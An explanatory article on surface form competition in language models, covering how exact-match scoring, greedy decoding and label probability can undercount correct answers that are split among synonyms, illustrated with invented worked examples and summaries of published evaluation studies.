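# Surface form competition and exact-match scoring of language models

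## How a language model predicts a word and how its answer is marked

Surface form competition occurs when a language model splits its limited probability among different strings that express the same answer. If the right answer to a question is "computer", a model may put part of its probability on "computer" and part on "PC", so neither string gets the full amount. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition* and argued that it leads researchers to underestimate what language models can do.

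The effect matters mostly to people who test models. The simplest automatic way to mark a written answer is exact match, in which a program compares the answer with the label, the one string the test's makers listed as correct, and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A surface form is any string that can express an answer. "Computer" and "PC" are different surface forms of the same answer, but under exact match only the one listed as the label earns the point.

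### From scores to strings

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for each thing that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" is a likely next word and "wasn't" is an unlikely one.

Strictly speaking, language models predict tokens, not words. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which has between 50,000 and 200,000 entries in large models. Most common English words are single tokens, which often include the space before the word, and a capital letter can change how a word splits. Words in other languages tend to split into more tokens. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

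The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a four-word vocabulary, the scores 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities always add up to 1, so one token's probability can rise only if the probability of others falls. Since e to any power is greater than zero, every token gets some probability, even one that would make no sense in the context.

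To produce longer text, the model adds the chosen token to the context and computes a fresh set of probabilities. This also gives the probability of a whole string. For a prompt x and a string y made of the tokens y₁ to yₖ, it is the product

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". In the textbook example "all" has probability 0.44, and once "all" is in place "the" has 0.77, so the string "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Every factor is at most 1. A string can therefore never be more probable than its own first token, and long answers tend to get small numbers just for being long. In practice programs add up the logarithms of the factors, which ranks strings in the same order and avoids vanishingly small numbers.

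The product is the probability that the continuation starts with the string. If the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the probability of "Charles" includes the probability of every continuation that begins "Charles Darwin".

### Greedy decoding and sampling

A program turns these probabilities into an answer by choosing tokens, which is called decoding. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same model and prompt produce the same string each time.

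Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable string, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the most likely first token has probability 0.50 and the most likely token after it has probability 0.40, so the two-token string has probability 0.20. Another first token has probability 0.40, but the most likely token after it has probability 0.90, so that string has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding picks the 0.50 token first and so misses the more probable string. This cannot happen when answers are one token long.

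Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" would follow "So long and thanks for" in about 44 draws out of 100. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing all the scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding, and at 10 it falls to 0.27, where the four words have nearly equal probabilities.

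Jurafsky and Martin advise against greedy decoding for general use because it produces generic, repetitive text. Plain sampling often produces odd text, because each odd token is rare but there are so many of them that together they turn up often. These problems matter less in a test of short answers, where a predictable answer is acceptable. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) includes both methods in its comparison of test set-ups. Greedy decoding gives one fixed output per question, while sampling at temperature 1 gives an estimate of the model's expected score.

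### Open tasks and three ways to mark them

In an open word-prediction task, the model must produce a word or short phrase without being given options. For example, the LAMBADA benchmark by Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) consists of excerpts from novels with the last word missing, which the model must supply. In one, the narrator sits under a tree with a breakfast of toast, fruit and cold water. The final sentence is "It almost made up for the lack of", and the label is "coffee".

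Other tasks are even shorter, such as giving the opposite of a word or the capital of a country. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses both tasks. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) does too, with "happy" → "sad" and "France" → "Paris" as its examples. The prompt need not explain the task. Todd and colleagues write out several solved pairs, add the new word, and let the model continue the pattern.

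Such tasks are usually marked by exact match, which gives 1 if the generated string equals the label after light clean-up, and 0 otherwise. The clean-up rules vary. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) puts the answer in lower case and removes articles and punctuation, so "Paris." matches the label "Paris" but "Paris, France" does not. Where a dataset lists several answers, the paper also accepts a match with any of them. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) notes that the quality of this kind of marking depends on how complete the list is, and LAMBADA lists only one word per passage.

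Top-k accuracy is more lenient. It gives the point if the label is among the model's k most probable answers, where the tester picks k. In *Are Some Words Worth More than Others?*, Dudy and Bedrick (2020) had in mind something like a phone keyboard, which offers several words for the user to choose from. They tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Wikipedia articles after further training it on similar text. Its first guess was the right next word 35.6% of the time, and the right word was among its top ten guesses 67.8% of the time.

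When words have several tokens, a top-10 score depends on what is ranked. Dudy and Bedrick counted a word as a hit if each of its tokens was among the model's ten most likely tokens at that step. A long word can pass this test even when the whole word has a tiny probability, so their top-10 figure is fairly generous.

Label probability is the probability the model gives to the label as the continuation of the prompt, which is the product of token probabilities described above. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a test reports its average over all items. The model doesn't have to generate anything. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) points out that a model can score a fixed string in a single pass, whereas generation takes one step per token.

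The same pass can also show whether greedy decoding would have produced the label. For each request, the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing tool, returns the logarithm of the string's probability and whether greedy decoding would give that string. The second result is exact match before any clean-up, so testers of open-weight models can get label probability as well with almost no extra work.

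Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who develop the harness, complain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many companies' interfaces do not expose the probabilities their commercial models assign to words. Outside testers of those models have only the generated text to mark.

### Multiple choice by sequence scoring

Biderman and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty in marking open answers to what they call the Key Problem. People can express one idea in many ways, and the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. The most common workaround is to turn the open question into a multiple-choice one.

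A language model that generates freely may answer a multiple-choice question with a string that is not among the options. Sequence scoring avoids this by computing the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt and counting the most probable one as the model's choice. In the notation of *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023), the choice is the option ℓ in the list 𝓛 with the largest P(ℓ | x), where x is the prompt. For example, to classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", one can ask for its sentiment and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". A third word may be more probable than both without changing the result.

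The tester must also choose which strings to score. Qian and colleagues distinguish three formats. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester scores the full text of each answer. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the answers as A, B, C and D, and the tester scores only the letters. In the hybrid format, the prompt lists the answers without letters, and the tester scores their full text. Short answers tend to have higher raw probabilities, so testers who score full texts often divide the logarithm of each option's probability by its length in characters.

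The format can greatly affect a model's score. Biderman and colleagues tested several older models on a set of school science questions in both the cloze and the lettered format. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% correct with cloze to 72.4% with letters, while Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give on four options. The lettered format also requires a model to match an answer to its letter, and I'd guess that this, rather than weak science knowledge, caused much of Falcon's drop.

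### A worked example

In this example, the prompt is "He stayed in bed because he felt" and the label is "sick". The table gives two versions of what a model might predict. The numbers are invented, and each of the four words counts as a single token.

| Next word | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| tired | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ill | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| sick | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| unwell | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| all else | 0.08 | 0.18 |

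In case A, greedy decoding produces "tired", so exact match gives 0. Two words are more probable than "sick", so top-2 accuracy is also 0 and top-3 accuracy is 1. The label probability is 0.24.

In case B, 0.10 of the probability of "tired" moves to words outside the table. Greedy decoding now produces "ill", so exact match is still 0. "Sick" moves up to second place, because no word in "all else" can have a probability above 0.18, and top-2 accuracy changes from 0 to 1. The label probability is still 0.24, so sampling at temperature 1 would produce "sick" in about 24 draws out of 100 in either case.

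With sequence scoring, the result depends on the options. If they are "sick", "hungry" and "proud", the model chooses "sick" in both cases, because the other two words have a combined probability of at most 0.08 in case A and 0.18 in case B. If "tired" replaces "hungry", the model gets the item wrong in case A, where "tired" has a probability of 0.30 and "sick" 0.24, and right in case B, where "sick" has 0.24 and "tired" 0.20.

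## Which strings count as the same answer

In the example of the man who stayed in bed, "ill" and "unwell" are the same answer as the label "sick", and "tired" is a different one. These cases are fairly easy, but a tester who wants the total probability of an answer has to judge every string the model might produce, and many are harder.

### The answer class

The answer class is the set of all strings that count as the same answer as the label in a given context. Wiegreffe and colleagues define such a set for every option of a multiple-choice question, since wrong options have synonyms too. If one option is "whirlpool bath", its set might also contain "bath" and "bathtub". In an open task, the set that matters is the one around the label. If 𝒢 is that set and x is the prompt, the class probability is

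P(𝒢 | x) = Σ P(z | x), summed over every string z in 𝒢

The label always belongs to 𝒢, so the class probability is never lower than the label probability. In case A of the earlier example, "sick" has probability 0.24, "ill" 0.28 and "unwell" 0.10, so the class probability is 0.62.

Summing the probabilities of the strings in the set is only right if no string is the beginning of another. The probability of "United States" already includes that of "United States of America", so adding the two would count the longer string twice. The probability of "United States" also includes that of "United States Virgin Islands", which is a different place. A tester can avoid both problems by counting a string only when the model ends its answer there.

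Testers rarely know every string that counts as the same answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that many tokens in a model's vocabulary may be partial synonyms of the answer. Testers therefore usually add up the probabilities of an incomplete list of strings, and the total is too low if every string on the list counts as the same answer.

Whether two strings count as the same answer also depends on the question. Holtzman and colleagues define competing strings as ones that represent the same concept "in a given context". "Unwell" can replace "sick" in describing a patient but not in "a sick joke". "PC" can mean a computer or, in a British police report, a constable.

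Two strings that count as the same answer in one task may count as different answers in another. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave models tasks such as turning "cat" into "cats" and "house" into "maison". Rejecting "cat" when the label is "cats" would be too strict in most tests, but in the pluralization task "cat" is the mistake the test should catch. Similarly, "house" and "maison" mean the same thing, but a test of translation into French can accept only "maison".

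### From capital letters to dates

The most trivial variants differ only in capitalization or spacing. "Paris", "paris" and "Paris" with a space in front are separate strings to a model, though any reader would treat them as the same answer. Cleaning up the generated text before scoring removes these differences, but the model has still divided its probability among the variants.

Differences in articles, punctuation and small function words usually don't change the answer either, but exact match can still reject them. After the usual clean-up, "the Gospel of Luke" matches "Gospel of Luke", but "in the Gospel of Luke" does not, and "s-block" becomes "sblock", which still differs from "s block". Both mismatches come from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo et al., 2023), which collects correct answers that exact match had rejected. Differences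 in inflection are usually harmless too, unless the grammar of the sentence or the task requires a particular form.

A name can have many forms. Holtzman and colleagues list "USA", "United States", "United States of America" and the rarer "U.S. of A.", and Kamalloo and colleagues found "B. R. Ambedkar" where the label was the full name. Whether two names count as the same answer can also depend on the question. Sun Life Stadium has also been called Joe Robbie Stadium and Pro Player Stadium, but only one of these names is right if a question asks what the stadium was called in a certain year.

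True synonyms are less common than they seem. Kamalloo and colleagues count "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" as synonymous answers, though a simulator and a world are not quite the same thing. Whether two terms are interchangeable can also depend on the purpose. A bathtub works as well as a whirlpool bath for someone who wants to get under water, but not for someone ordering bathroom fixtures.

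The hardest cases are answers that are more or less specific than the label. For example, "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers to "When was Barack Obama born?" *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (2024) pairs each question with correct answers at several levels of detail, and scores a model both for being right and for being informative. Kamalloo and colleagues accept answers at either level of detail, so they count "Orlando, Florida" as a correct answer to where the Citrus Bowl takes place, alongside the name of the stadium.

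Other researchers use different rules. *Return or Revise?* (2026) uses a language model to mark short answers, with a prompt that allows aliases, abbreviations and different date formats but gives no credit for broader or narrower answers. Under that rule, "1961" would probably be marked wrong if the label were the full date.

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, use a one-way rule under which an answer passes if it is equivalent to the label or better. They published over 23,000 human judgements based on this rule. On a natural reading, "July 4, 1960" can replace the label "1960", but "1960" cannot replace the label "July 4, 1960", because it leaves out the month and day. The set of accepted answers therefore depends on which string the dataset's makers happened to write as the label.

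Kamalloo and colleagues also counted how often each kind of mismatch occurred among 493 answers that people accepted but exact match rejected. The answers came from 12 systems responding to 301 questions. Of these answers, 50.3% expressed the same meaning as the label in different words. The largest groups among them were answers with a few more or fewer words than the label (11.4%), answers that included the label in an explanatory sentence (10.1%) and variants of a name (9.3%). Another 15.0% were more or less specific than the label.

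A further 20.6% came from questions that ask for a list or an example, and most of the rest came from ambiguous questions and wrong labels. Many of these answers are not variants of the label. When asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, a system answered with the postal service, which was correct but not listed as an answer.

### Different answers that are also correct

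The opposite of "salty" can be "sweet", "fresh" or "bland", the three words that gained the most probability when Opiełka and colleagues steered a model towards antonyms. All three are good answers, but they mean different things. Popcorn is salty or sweet, water is salt or fresh, and soup without enough salt is bland. If the label is "sweet", its answer class includes "Sweet" but not "bland".

Suppose a model gives "sweet" a probability of 0.40, "Sweet" 0.05, "fresh" 0.20 and "bland" 0.15, and all four are correct answers. If the label is "sweet", the label probability is 0.40. The class probability, which also counts "Sweet", is 0.45, and the probability of some correct answer is 0.80. The gap of 0.05 between the first two is due to surface forms, and the gap of 0.35 between the last two is due to the question having several right answers.

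Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, make the same distinction in their eight-class scheme for marking open answers. The table below lists the classes from best to worst, with the first three tied for best. The example question is "Name three cities in Europe", the label is "Paris, Rome, Madrid", and the answers are made up.

| Class | What it means | Example answer |
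|---|---|---|
| exact | repeats the label | Paris, Rome, Madrid |
| equivalent | same meaning, other wording | Madrid, Rome and Paris |
| alternative-correct | different from the label, but correct | Oslo, Vienna, Lisbon |
| overinclusive-valid | correct, with true extra information | Paris in France, Rome in Italy, Madrid in Spain |
| partial | only part of what the question asks for | Paris and Rome |
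| overinclusive-invalid | correct, with false extra information | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| invalid | wrong | Lima, Tokyo, Cairo |
| contradictory | contradicts the label or the question | Europe has no cities |

The answer class is made up of the exact and equivalent answers. Alternative-correct answers should also be marked correct, but they are not in the class. Overinclusive-valid answers are borderline because they include the label's meaning and add to it.

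Yotkova and colleagues measured how often each class occurs by putting 1,000 science and general-knowledge questions to three older models and having human annotators sort the answers. Of GPT-4o's answers, 11% were exact, 27% equivalent and 24% alternative-correct. The figures were 5%, 30% and 24% for Qwen3-8B, and 8%, 23% and 10% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B therefore gave a different correct answer almost as often as they reworded the expected one. The models were instructed to answer in a short sentence, which helps explain why so few answers were exact. The questions also came from multiple-choice tests with the options removed, and these probably leave more room for alternative answers than a question about a capital city would.

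Comparing an answer with the label cannot show whether a different answer is also correct. Yotkova and colleagues built an automatic score based on whether the answer and the label imply each other. GPT-4o's answers averaged 79 out of 100 when they were equivalent to the label, 32 when they were correct alternatives and 26 when they were invalid. "Jupiter" and "Mars" may both answer a question about planets, but neither implies the other, so the correct answer that isn't the label scores nearly as low as a wrong one. A grader has to check such answers against the question and the facts.

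Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, draw a similar distinction while studying how to tell when a model is likely to be wrong. An existing method, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and treats a wide spread across groups as a sign of likely error. This works for a question like "What is the capital of France?" but fails for "What is a date?", where a calendar day, a fruit and a romantic evening are all reasonable answers. The method would flag a model that gives all three, but not one that repeats the same nonsense every time.

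They propose instead to count how many of the sampled answers are adequate, meaning plausible as a response to some reasonable reading of the prompt. The share of adequate answers estimates the total probability that the model assigns to such answers, even if they differ in meaning. Their annotators judged sameness and adequacy separately. They compared two answers to decide whether they meant the same thing given the question, and read a single answer to decide whether it was a plausible response.

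One of their examples is a story in which a girl's mother finds a red book in a library and later a green one. The acceptable answers to "What colour was it?" include both "red" and "green", which do not belong in the same answer class.

Ilia and Aziz tested the method on open models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using two question-answering datasets and a next-word task. The share of adequate answers predicted whether a response was correct better than semantic entropy did in nearly all comparisons, including on questions with only one reading. The models' answers varied mainly in wording on one set of ambiguous questions, but more often varied in meaning on the other two datasets. So when a model gives the label a low probability, a tester can't assume that the rest went to the label's synonyms.

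### What people write in the blank

People also disagree about the next word, which gives some idea of how many good answers an open word-prediction task has. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) used the Provo Corpus, which has 55 English passages of about 50 words each. At each of 2,687 points in these passages, about 40 people had read the text up to that point and written down a next word.

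The researchers measured disagreement with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when no word has a nonzero probability in both. If one group splits 50–50 between "sick" and "ill" and another splits 70–30, the distance is 0.2.

They first split the people at each point into two random halves, and the average distance between the halves was 0.42. The distance between people and models was larger, at 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for BLOOM (a model with 176 billion parameters), and 0.76 for the 2023 version of ChatGPT. They tested BLOOM on a random 669 of the points, because their access to it was limited, and ChatGPT on 500. To bring GPT-2 to the human level, they had to replace its predictions with human ones at about 60% of the points. GPT-2 did worst at the points where people disagreed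 most.

Some of this distance could come from synonyms, since "sick" and "ill" count as different words. Ilia and Aziz therefore grouped words with similar meanings, measured again, and found much the same pattern. The grouping was crude because it relied on a method that places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as opposites such as "sweet" and "bland" can. Still, the result suggests that much of the variation among people consists of different answers, not different forms of one answer.

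The 0.42 between the two halves is partly due to chance, because two groups of about 20 people will differ a little even if they think alike. Small groups also miss rare words. With 40 people, the smallest nonzero share a word can have is 2.5%, and a word nobody wrote gets zero. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, name this low resolution as one reason why model probabilities predict reading effort better than human guesses do. For the same reason, a list of what 40 people wrote is a poor guide to the rarer members of an answer class.

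Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used a larger sample of at least 100 people for each of 3,085 sentences. For one sentence, "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". "Hive" and "nest" might share an answer class here, but "wasp" is plainly a different answer, though a sensible one.

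They compared these answers with the predictions of Pythia, a family of small open models. The best-fitting model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three out of four people chose. The shortfall mostly remained when the researchers rescaled the model's probabilities to cover only the words people had written, so the model was also spreading its probability too evenly among the human answers. Larger Pythia models came closer to the human answers, but ChatGPT's poor result above suggests that size isn't the only factor.

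Training can narrow the gap. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, trained two models on all the words that people had written at each point in part of the Provo Corpus. On the rest of the corpus, the distance between human answers and those of Mistral-7B, a model already trained to follow instructions, fell from 0.81 to 0.50. The distance between two groups of people was 0.44. For GPT-2, the distance to human answers fell only from 0.61 to 0.55. The training also made Mistral worse at factual questions with a single correct answer.

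### Who draws the line

The makers of a dataset decide which strings count as correct by writing down one or more labels for each question. People who later test models on the dataset can add to the list. Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) did this automatically in *What's in a Name?*, using aliases from Freebase, a large database of people, places and things, and from Wikipedia for one of their three datasets. This raised the average number of accepted answers per question from 1.7 to 13.0 on Natural Questions, from 1 to 14.0 on TriviaQA and from 1 to 5.6 on SQuAD.

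Exact-match scoring marks correct answers as wrong when the set of accepted strings is too narrow. On Natural Questions, a model named Tim Cook as the head of Apple and got no credit because the label was "Timothy Donald Cook". Adding aliases to the accepted answers raised exact-match scores by 1.5 points on Natural Questions, 4.8 on TriviaQA and 0.7 on SQuAD. The gain was largest on TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are names that can be looked up in a database. These aliases help little when the answer is an ordinary word or phrase.

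The higher scores don't prove that the longer lists are better, because adding a string to the class can never lower the exact-match score or the class probability. Si and colleagues note that a list of every possible string would give perfect accuracy, so they checked by hand 50 answers per dataset that had changed from wrong to right. They judged 48, 47 and 50 of them correct in the three datasets.

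The same aliases did worse as training material. Si and colleagues also used them to find passages that seemed to contain the answer, and 16 of 50 such passages from SQuAD turned out to be wrong. The errors show how a class becomes too wide:

- One question asked which French city a torch relay started in. The label was "Paris", and the database gave "France" as an alias.
- Another asked for the nickname of Everton football club. The label was "the people's club", and "Everton F. C." counted as an alias, although the question asked for a different name.
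- A third asked for a number. The label was "3", and its alias "III" matched the name of a plant classification, "APG III".

Only the first of these is a mistake in the database. "Everton F. C." is another name for the club, and "III" is another way to write 3. They fail because the list of aliases does not depend on the question or the passage.

Human judges take account of both, but they don't always agree. Si and colleagues could not decide whether "Rufus" was a correct answer to who sang "Tell Me Something Good". The label was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", but Chaka Khan was a member of Rufus. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two co-authors judged 1,490 answers and disagreed on 202 of them (13.6%). Most disputes concerned questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date.

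Written rules make the decisions more consistent, but somebody has to choose the rules. The prompt in *Return or Revise?* lets the judge label an answer "ambiguous", and such answers are scored as wrong. Kamalloo and colleagues gave each disputed answer to a third annotator and went with the majority. The same borderline answer could pass under one procedure and fail under the other.

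## How answers with the same meaning compete for probability

Holtzman and colleagues explained surface form competition with a question from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A person wants to get under water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. Human readers pick "whirlpool bath" because it is the only option that makes sense. A language model given only the question spreads its probability over every possible answer, including "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are correct and more common but not on the list. This leaves less probability for "whirlpool bath", so a wrong option such as "puddle" can get the highest score under sequence scoring.

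Their second example changes only the wording of the correct option. The question is which nation in North America has the most people. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA" as an option, "Canada" had the higher probability. The prompt did not contain the options, so the model's predictions were the same both times.

Holtzman and colleagues concluded that choosing the most probable option favours answers with few other wordings, and that researchers therefore underestimate models. Some later papers use a narrower version of the idea. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives variants of "Paris" such as "PARIS" as an example, and addresses the problem by keeping the format and leading spaces of the answers consistent. This handles differences in capitals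 and spaces, but not different words for the same thing, such as "bathtub" and "whirlpool bath".

### A formula for the amount

Wiegreffe and colleagues turned the idea into a quantity. For each option, they subtract the probability of the option's own string from the probability of its whole answer class, and then add up the differences:

SFC(𝓛, x) = Σ [P(𝒢_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x)], summed over every option ℓ in the list 𝓛

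Here x is the prompt and 𝒢_ℓ is the answer class of option ℓ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the options are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". The model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.05, "bathtub" 0.45 and "a bathtub" 0.20, so the class for "whirlpool bath" has 0.70. It gives "puddle" 0.08 and "a puddle" 0.01, so the class for "puddle" has 0.09. The formula gives (0.70 − 0.05) + (0.09 − 0.08) = 0.66. Sequence scoring picks "puddle", because 0.08 is more than 0.05. Wiegreffe and colleagues also define the choice a model would make without competition as the option whose class has the highest probability, which here is "whirlpool bath".

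A large value does not mean that the model chose the wrong answer. If "whirlpool bath" had 0.10 of the 0.70 instead of 0.05, sequence scoring would pick it, and the formula would still give 0.61. The sum also includes the synonyms of wrong options, and losing probability to synonyms can make a wrong option lose as easily as a right one.

In an open word-prediction task there is only one label, so the sum has a single term. In the example of the man who stayed in bed, the class of "sick" has probability 0.62 and "sick" itself has 0.24, so the sum is 0.62 − 0.24 = 0.38 in both case A and case B.

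The word "competition" can mislead here, because removing "ill" and "unwell" in case A would not make "sick" the top answer. If a programmer deleted these two words from the vocabulary, the softmax would divide their combined 0.38 among the remaining words in proportion to their existing probabilities. "Sick" would rise from 0.24 to 0.39 and "tired" from 0.30 to 0.48, so "tired" would still rank first. "Sick" overtakes "tired" only if it gains over 0.06 more than "tired" does. This happens when a tester adds up the probabilities of the three synonyms and credits "sick" with the whole 0.38. A model trained on English without "ill" and "unwell" would probably give "sick" most of the 0.38 too, but that would be a different model.

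### From multiple choice to open answers

Holtzman and colleagues' 2021 claim was about multiple choice. They left the effect on generated text to future work, though they suspected that competition might be why models produce bland text when uncertain. They also thought open-ended answers were fairly safe from this problem, since a generated answer is likely to be valid as long as most of the probability is on valid strings.

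This is right if the program samples its answer and the grader accepts any valid string. In cases A and B, about 62 of 100 sampled answers would be "sick", "ill" or "unwell". It is wrong for greedy decoding with exact match, where a model that gives the right meaning a probability of 0.62 can score zero in two ways.

In case B, greedy decoding produces "ill", which is correct but marked wrong. It would get the point with a longer list of accepted answers or a human grader.

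In case A, greedy decoding produces "tired", which is wrong, and a grader who sees only the output could not justify giving it the point. Yet the model put more than twice as much probability on the right meaning as on "tired". Greedy decoding still produces "tired" because it compares individual words, and the probability of the right meaning was split among three of them.

A better grader therefore fixes case B but not case A. Fixing case A requires either changing how the program chooses the answer or grading the model's probabilities instead of its output.

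The probability can be split much further. Suppose a model spreads 0.90 evenly over ten ways to express the right answer, 0.09 each, and puts the remaining 0.10 on one wrong string. Greedy decoding then produces the wrong string. Real answers rarely have ten equally likely forms, but the example shows that no total probability below 1 on the right answer is enough by itself to guarantee that the model will produce it.

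Neither exact match nor greedy decoding accounts for different strings having the same meaning. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats decoding as a decision problem, in which the best output depends on how one scores mistakes. Exact match counts every string other than the target as equally wrong, so the best output under it is the most probable string.

In Case A, the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate, so that each word's probability is its chance of being the intended one. Under exact match, "tired" has the highest expected score, at 0.30, against 0.24 for "sick". If any word with the intended meaning earns the point, "sick", "ill" and "unwell" tie for the highest expected score, at 0.62 each, and "tired" still has 0.30 if it has no synonyms of its own.

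Castel, Ram and colleagues (2021), in *How Optimal is Greedy Decoding for Extractive Question Answering?*, give a rough idea of how often each kind of zero occurs. They trained Google's T5 model on small sets of questions whose answers are phrases from a given passage, and compared greedy decoding with an algorithm that finds the most probable phrase in the passage. For the models trained on 1,024 examples, they examined up to 20 cases from each dataset in which the algorithm found the label and greedy decoding did not.

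In 48.1% of these cases the greedy answer had the correct meaning, like "ill" in case B. For example, the model wrote "60%" where the label was "sixty percent", "he shamed him" for "shamed", and "Queen Elizabeth II" for "the Queen". The 48.1% includes 17.6% that Castel and colleagues attributed to errors in the dataset, typically because the passage contained several correct phrases and the dataset listed only one. In the other 51.9% the greedy answer was wrong.

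Not all of these wrong answers resemble case A. Castel and colleagues did not measure how much probability the label's synonyms had, and greedy decoding can also miss the most probable string when an answer has several tokens. The 51.9% is therefore an upper limit on the share that competition caused. The cases were also uncommon. After training on 1,024 examples, greedy decoding matched the algorithm's output on 78% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset.

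### Why a label above one half always wins

Neither kind of zero can happen if the label has a probability above 0.5. For a one-token label, all the other tokens together have a probability below 0.5, so none of them can be more probable than the label.

The same is true of longer labels. The probability of a label made of the tokens y₁ to yₖ is a product of factors that are at most 1, so it cannot be larger than any of them. If the product is above 0.5, every factor is too. The label's first token is therefore more probable than any other first token, and greedy decoding picks it. The second factor is the probability of y₂ given the prompt plus y₁, so greedy decoding picks y₂ next for the same reason, and so on through yₖ.

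Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) proved this for outputs of a fixed length in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They also showed that 0.5 is the lowest threshold that works, because at 0.5 or below greedy decoding misses the most probable string for some models.

Answers vary in length, so the label's probability has to include the probability that the answer ends there. A model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.90 as the start of its continuation and then go on with ", France". Greedy decoding would then output "Paris, France", which fails exact match. The guarantee covers exact match only if the model also gives a high enough probability to stopping after "Paris", or if the testing program cuts the answer off there.

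If the label's probability is above 0.5, the exact-match score is guaranteed to be 1, no matter how many synonyms the label has, what the other strings mean, or how the model divides the remaining probability among them.

The average label probability also gives a minimum exact-match score for a whole test. Let m be that average and F the share of items where the label has a probability above 0.5. The label's probability is at most 1 on those items and at most 0.5 on the others, so m ≤ F + 0.5 × (1 − F), which gives F ≥ 2m − 1. Greedy decoding gets all the items counted in F right, so a model with an average label probability of 0.80 must score at least 60%. At an average of 0.50 or less, the minimum is zero.

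### What happens below one half

Below 0.5, the result depends on how the model divides the rest of its probability. The table repeats the two earlier cases and adds a third, in which no word in "all else" has a probability above 0.20.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| tired | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ill | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| sick (the label) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| unwell | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
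| all else | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Class probability | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Greedy answer | tired | ill | sick |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The label "sick" has probability 0.24 in all three cases, but only case C is scored correct. In that case the model puts just 0.26 on the right meaning, far less than in the other two. "Sick" is still the top answer because the remaining 0.76 is split among other words that each have less than 0.24. There must be at least four of these words, since three would total less than 0.72.

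The worst split for a label is one where a single rival has all the remaining probability. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses this split to estimate cautiously how often greedy decoding picks a given token. A label with 0.40 loses to one rival with 0.60, but it beats two rivals with 0.30 each. Whether the loss looks like case A or case B depends on whether the winning rival has the same meaning as the label.

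Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) overstate the threshold in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* when they write that a probability of one half or less "precisely identifies the circumstances under which greedy decoding fails". They prove only that it fails for some models and prompts. Case C is a counterexample to the stronger wording, because greedy decoding finds the most probable string even though its probability is only 0.24.

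Longer strings bring an extra danger, which Fu and colleagues describe as a trap. The most probable first token can lead greedy decoding away from the most probable string, as in the earlier example with two tokens.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) report a real case of this in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They gave a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and tested whether it would produce the next 50. The correct token was the model's first choice for 36 tokens in a row and its second choice for the next one. Greedy decoding took the first choice there and never returned to the text, but it would have reproduced the rest if it had taken the second. The whole correct passage was more probable than what greedy decoding produced. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step had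 a 16.2% chance of producing the complete passage.

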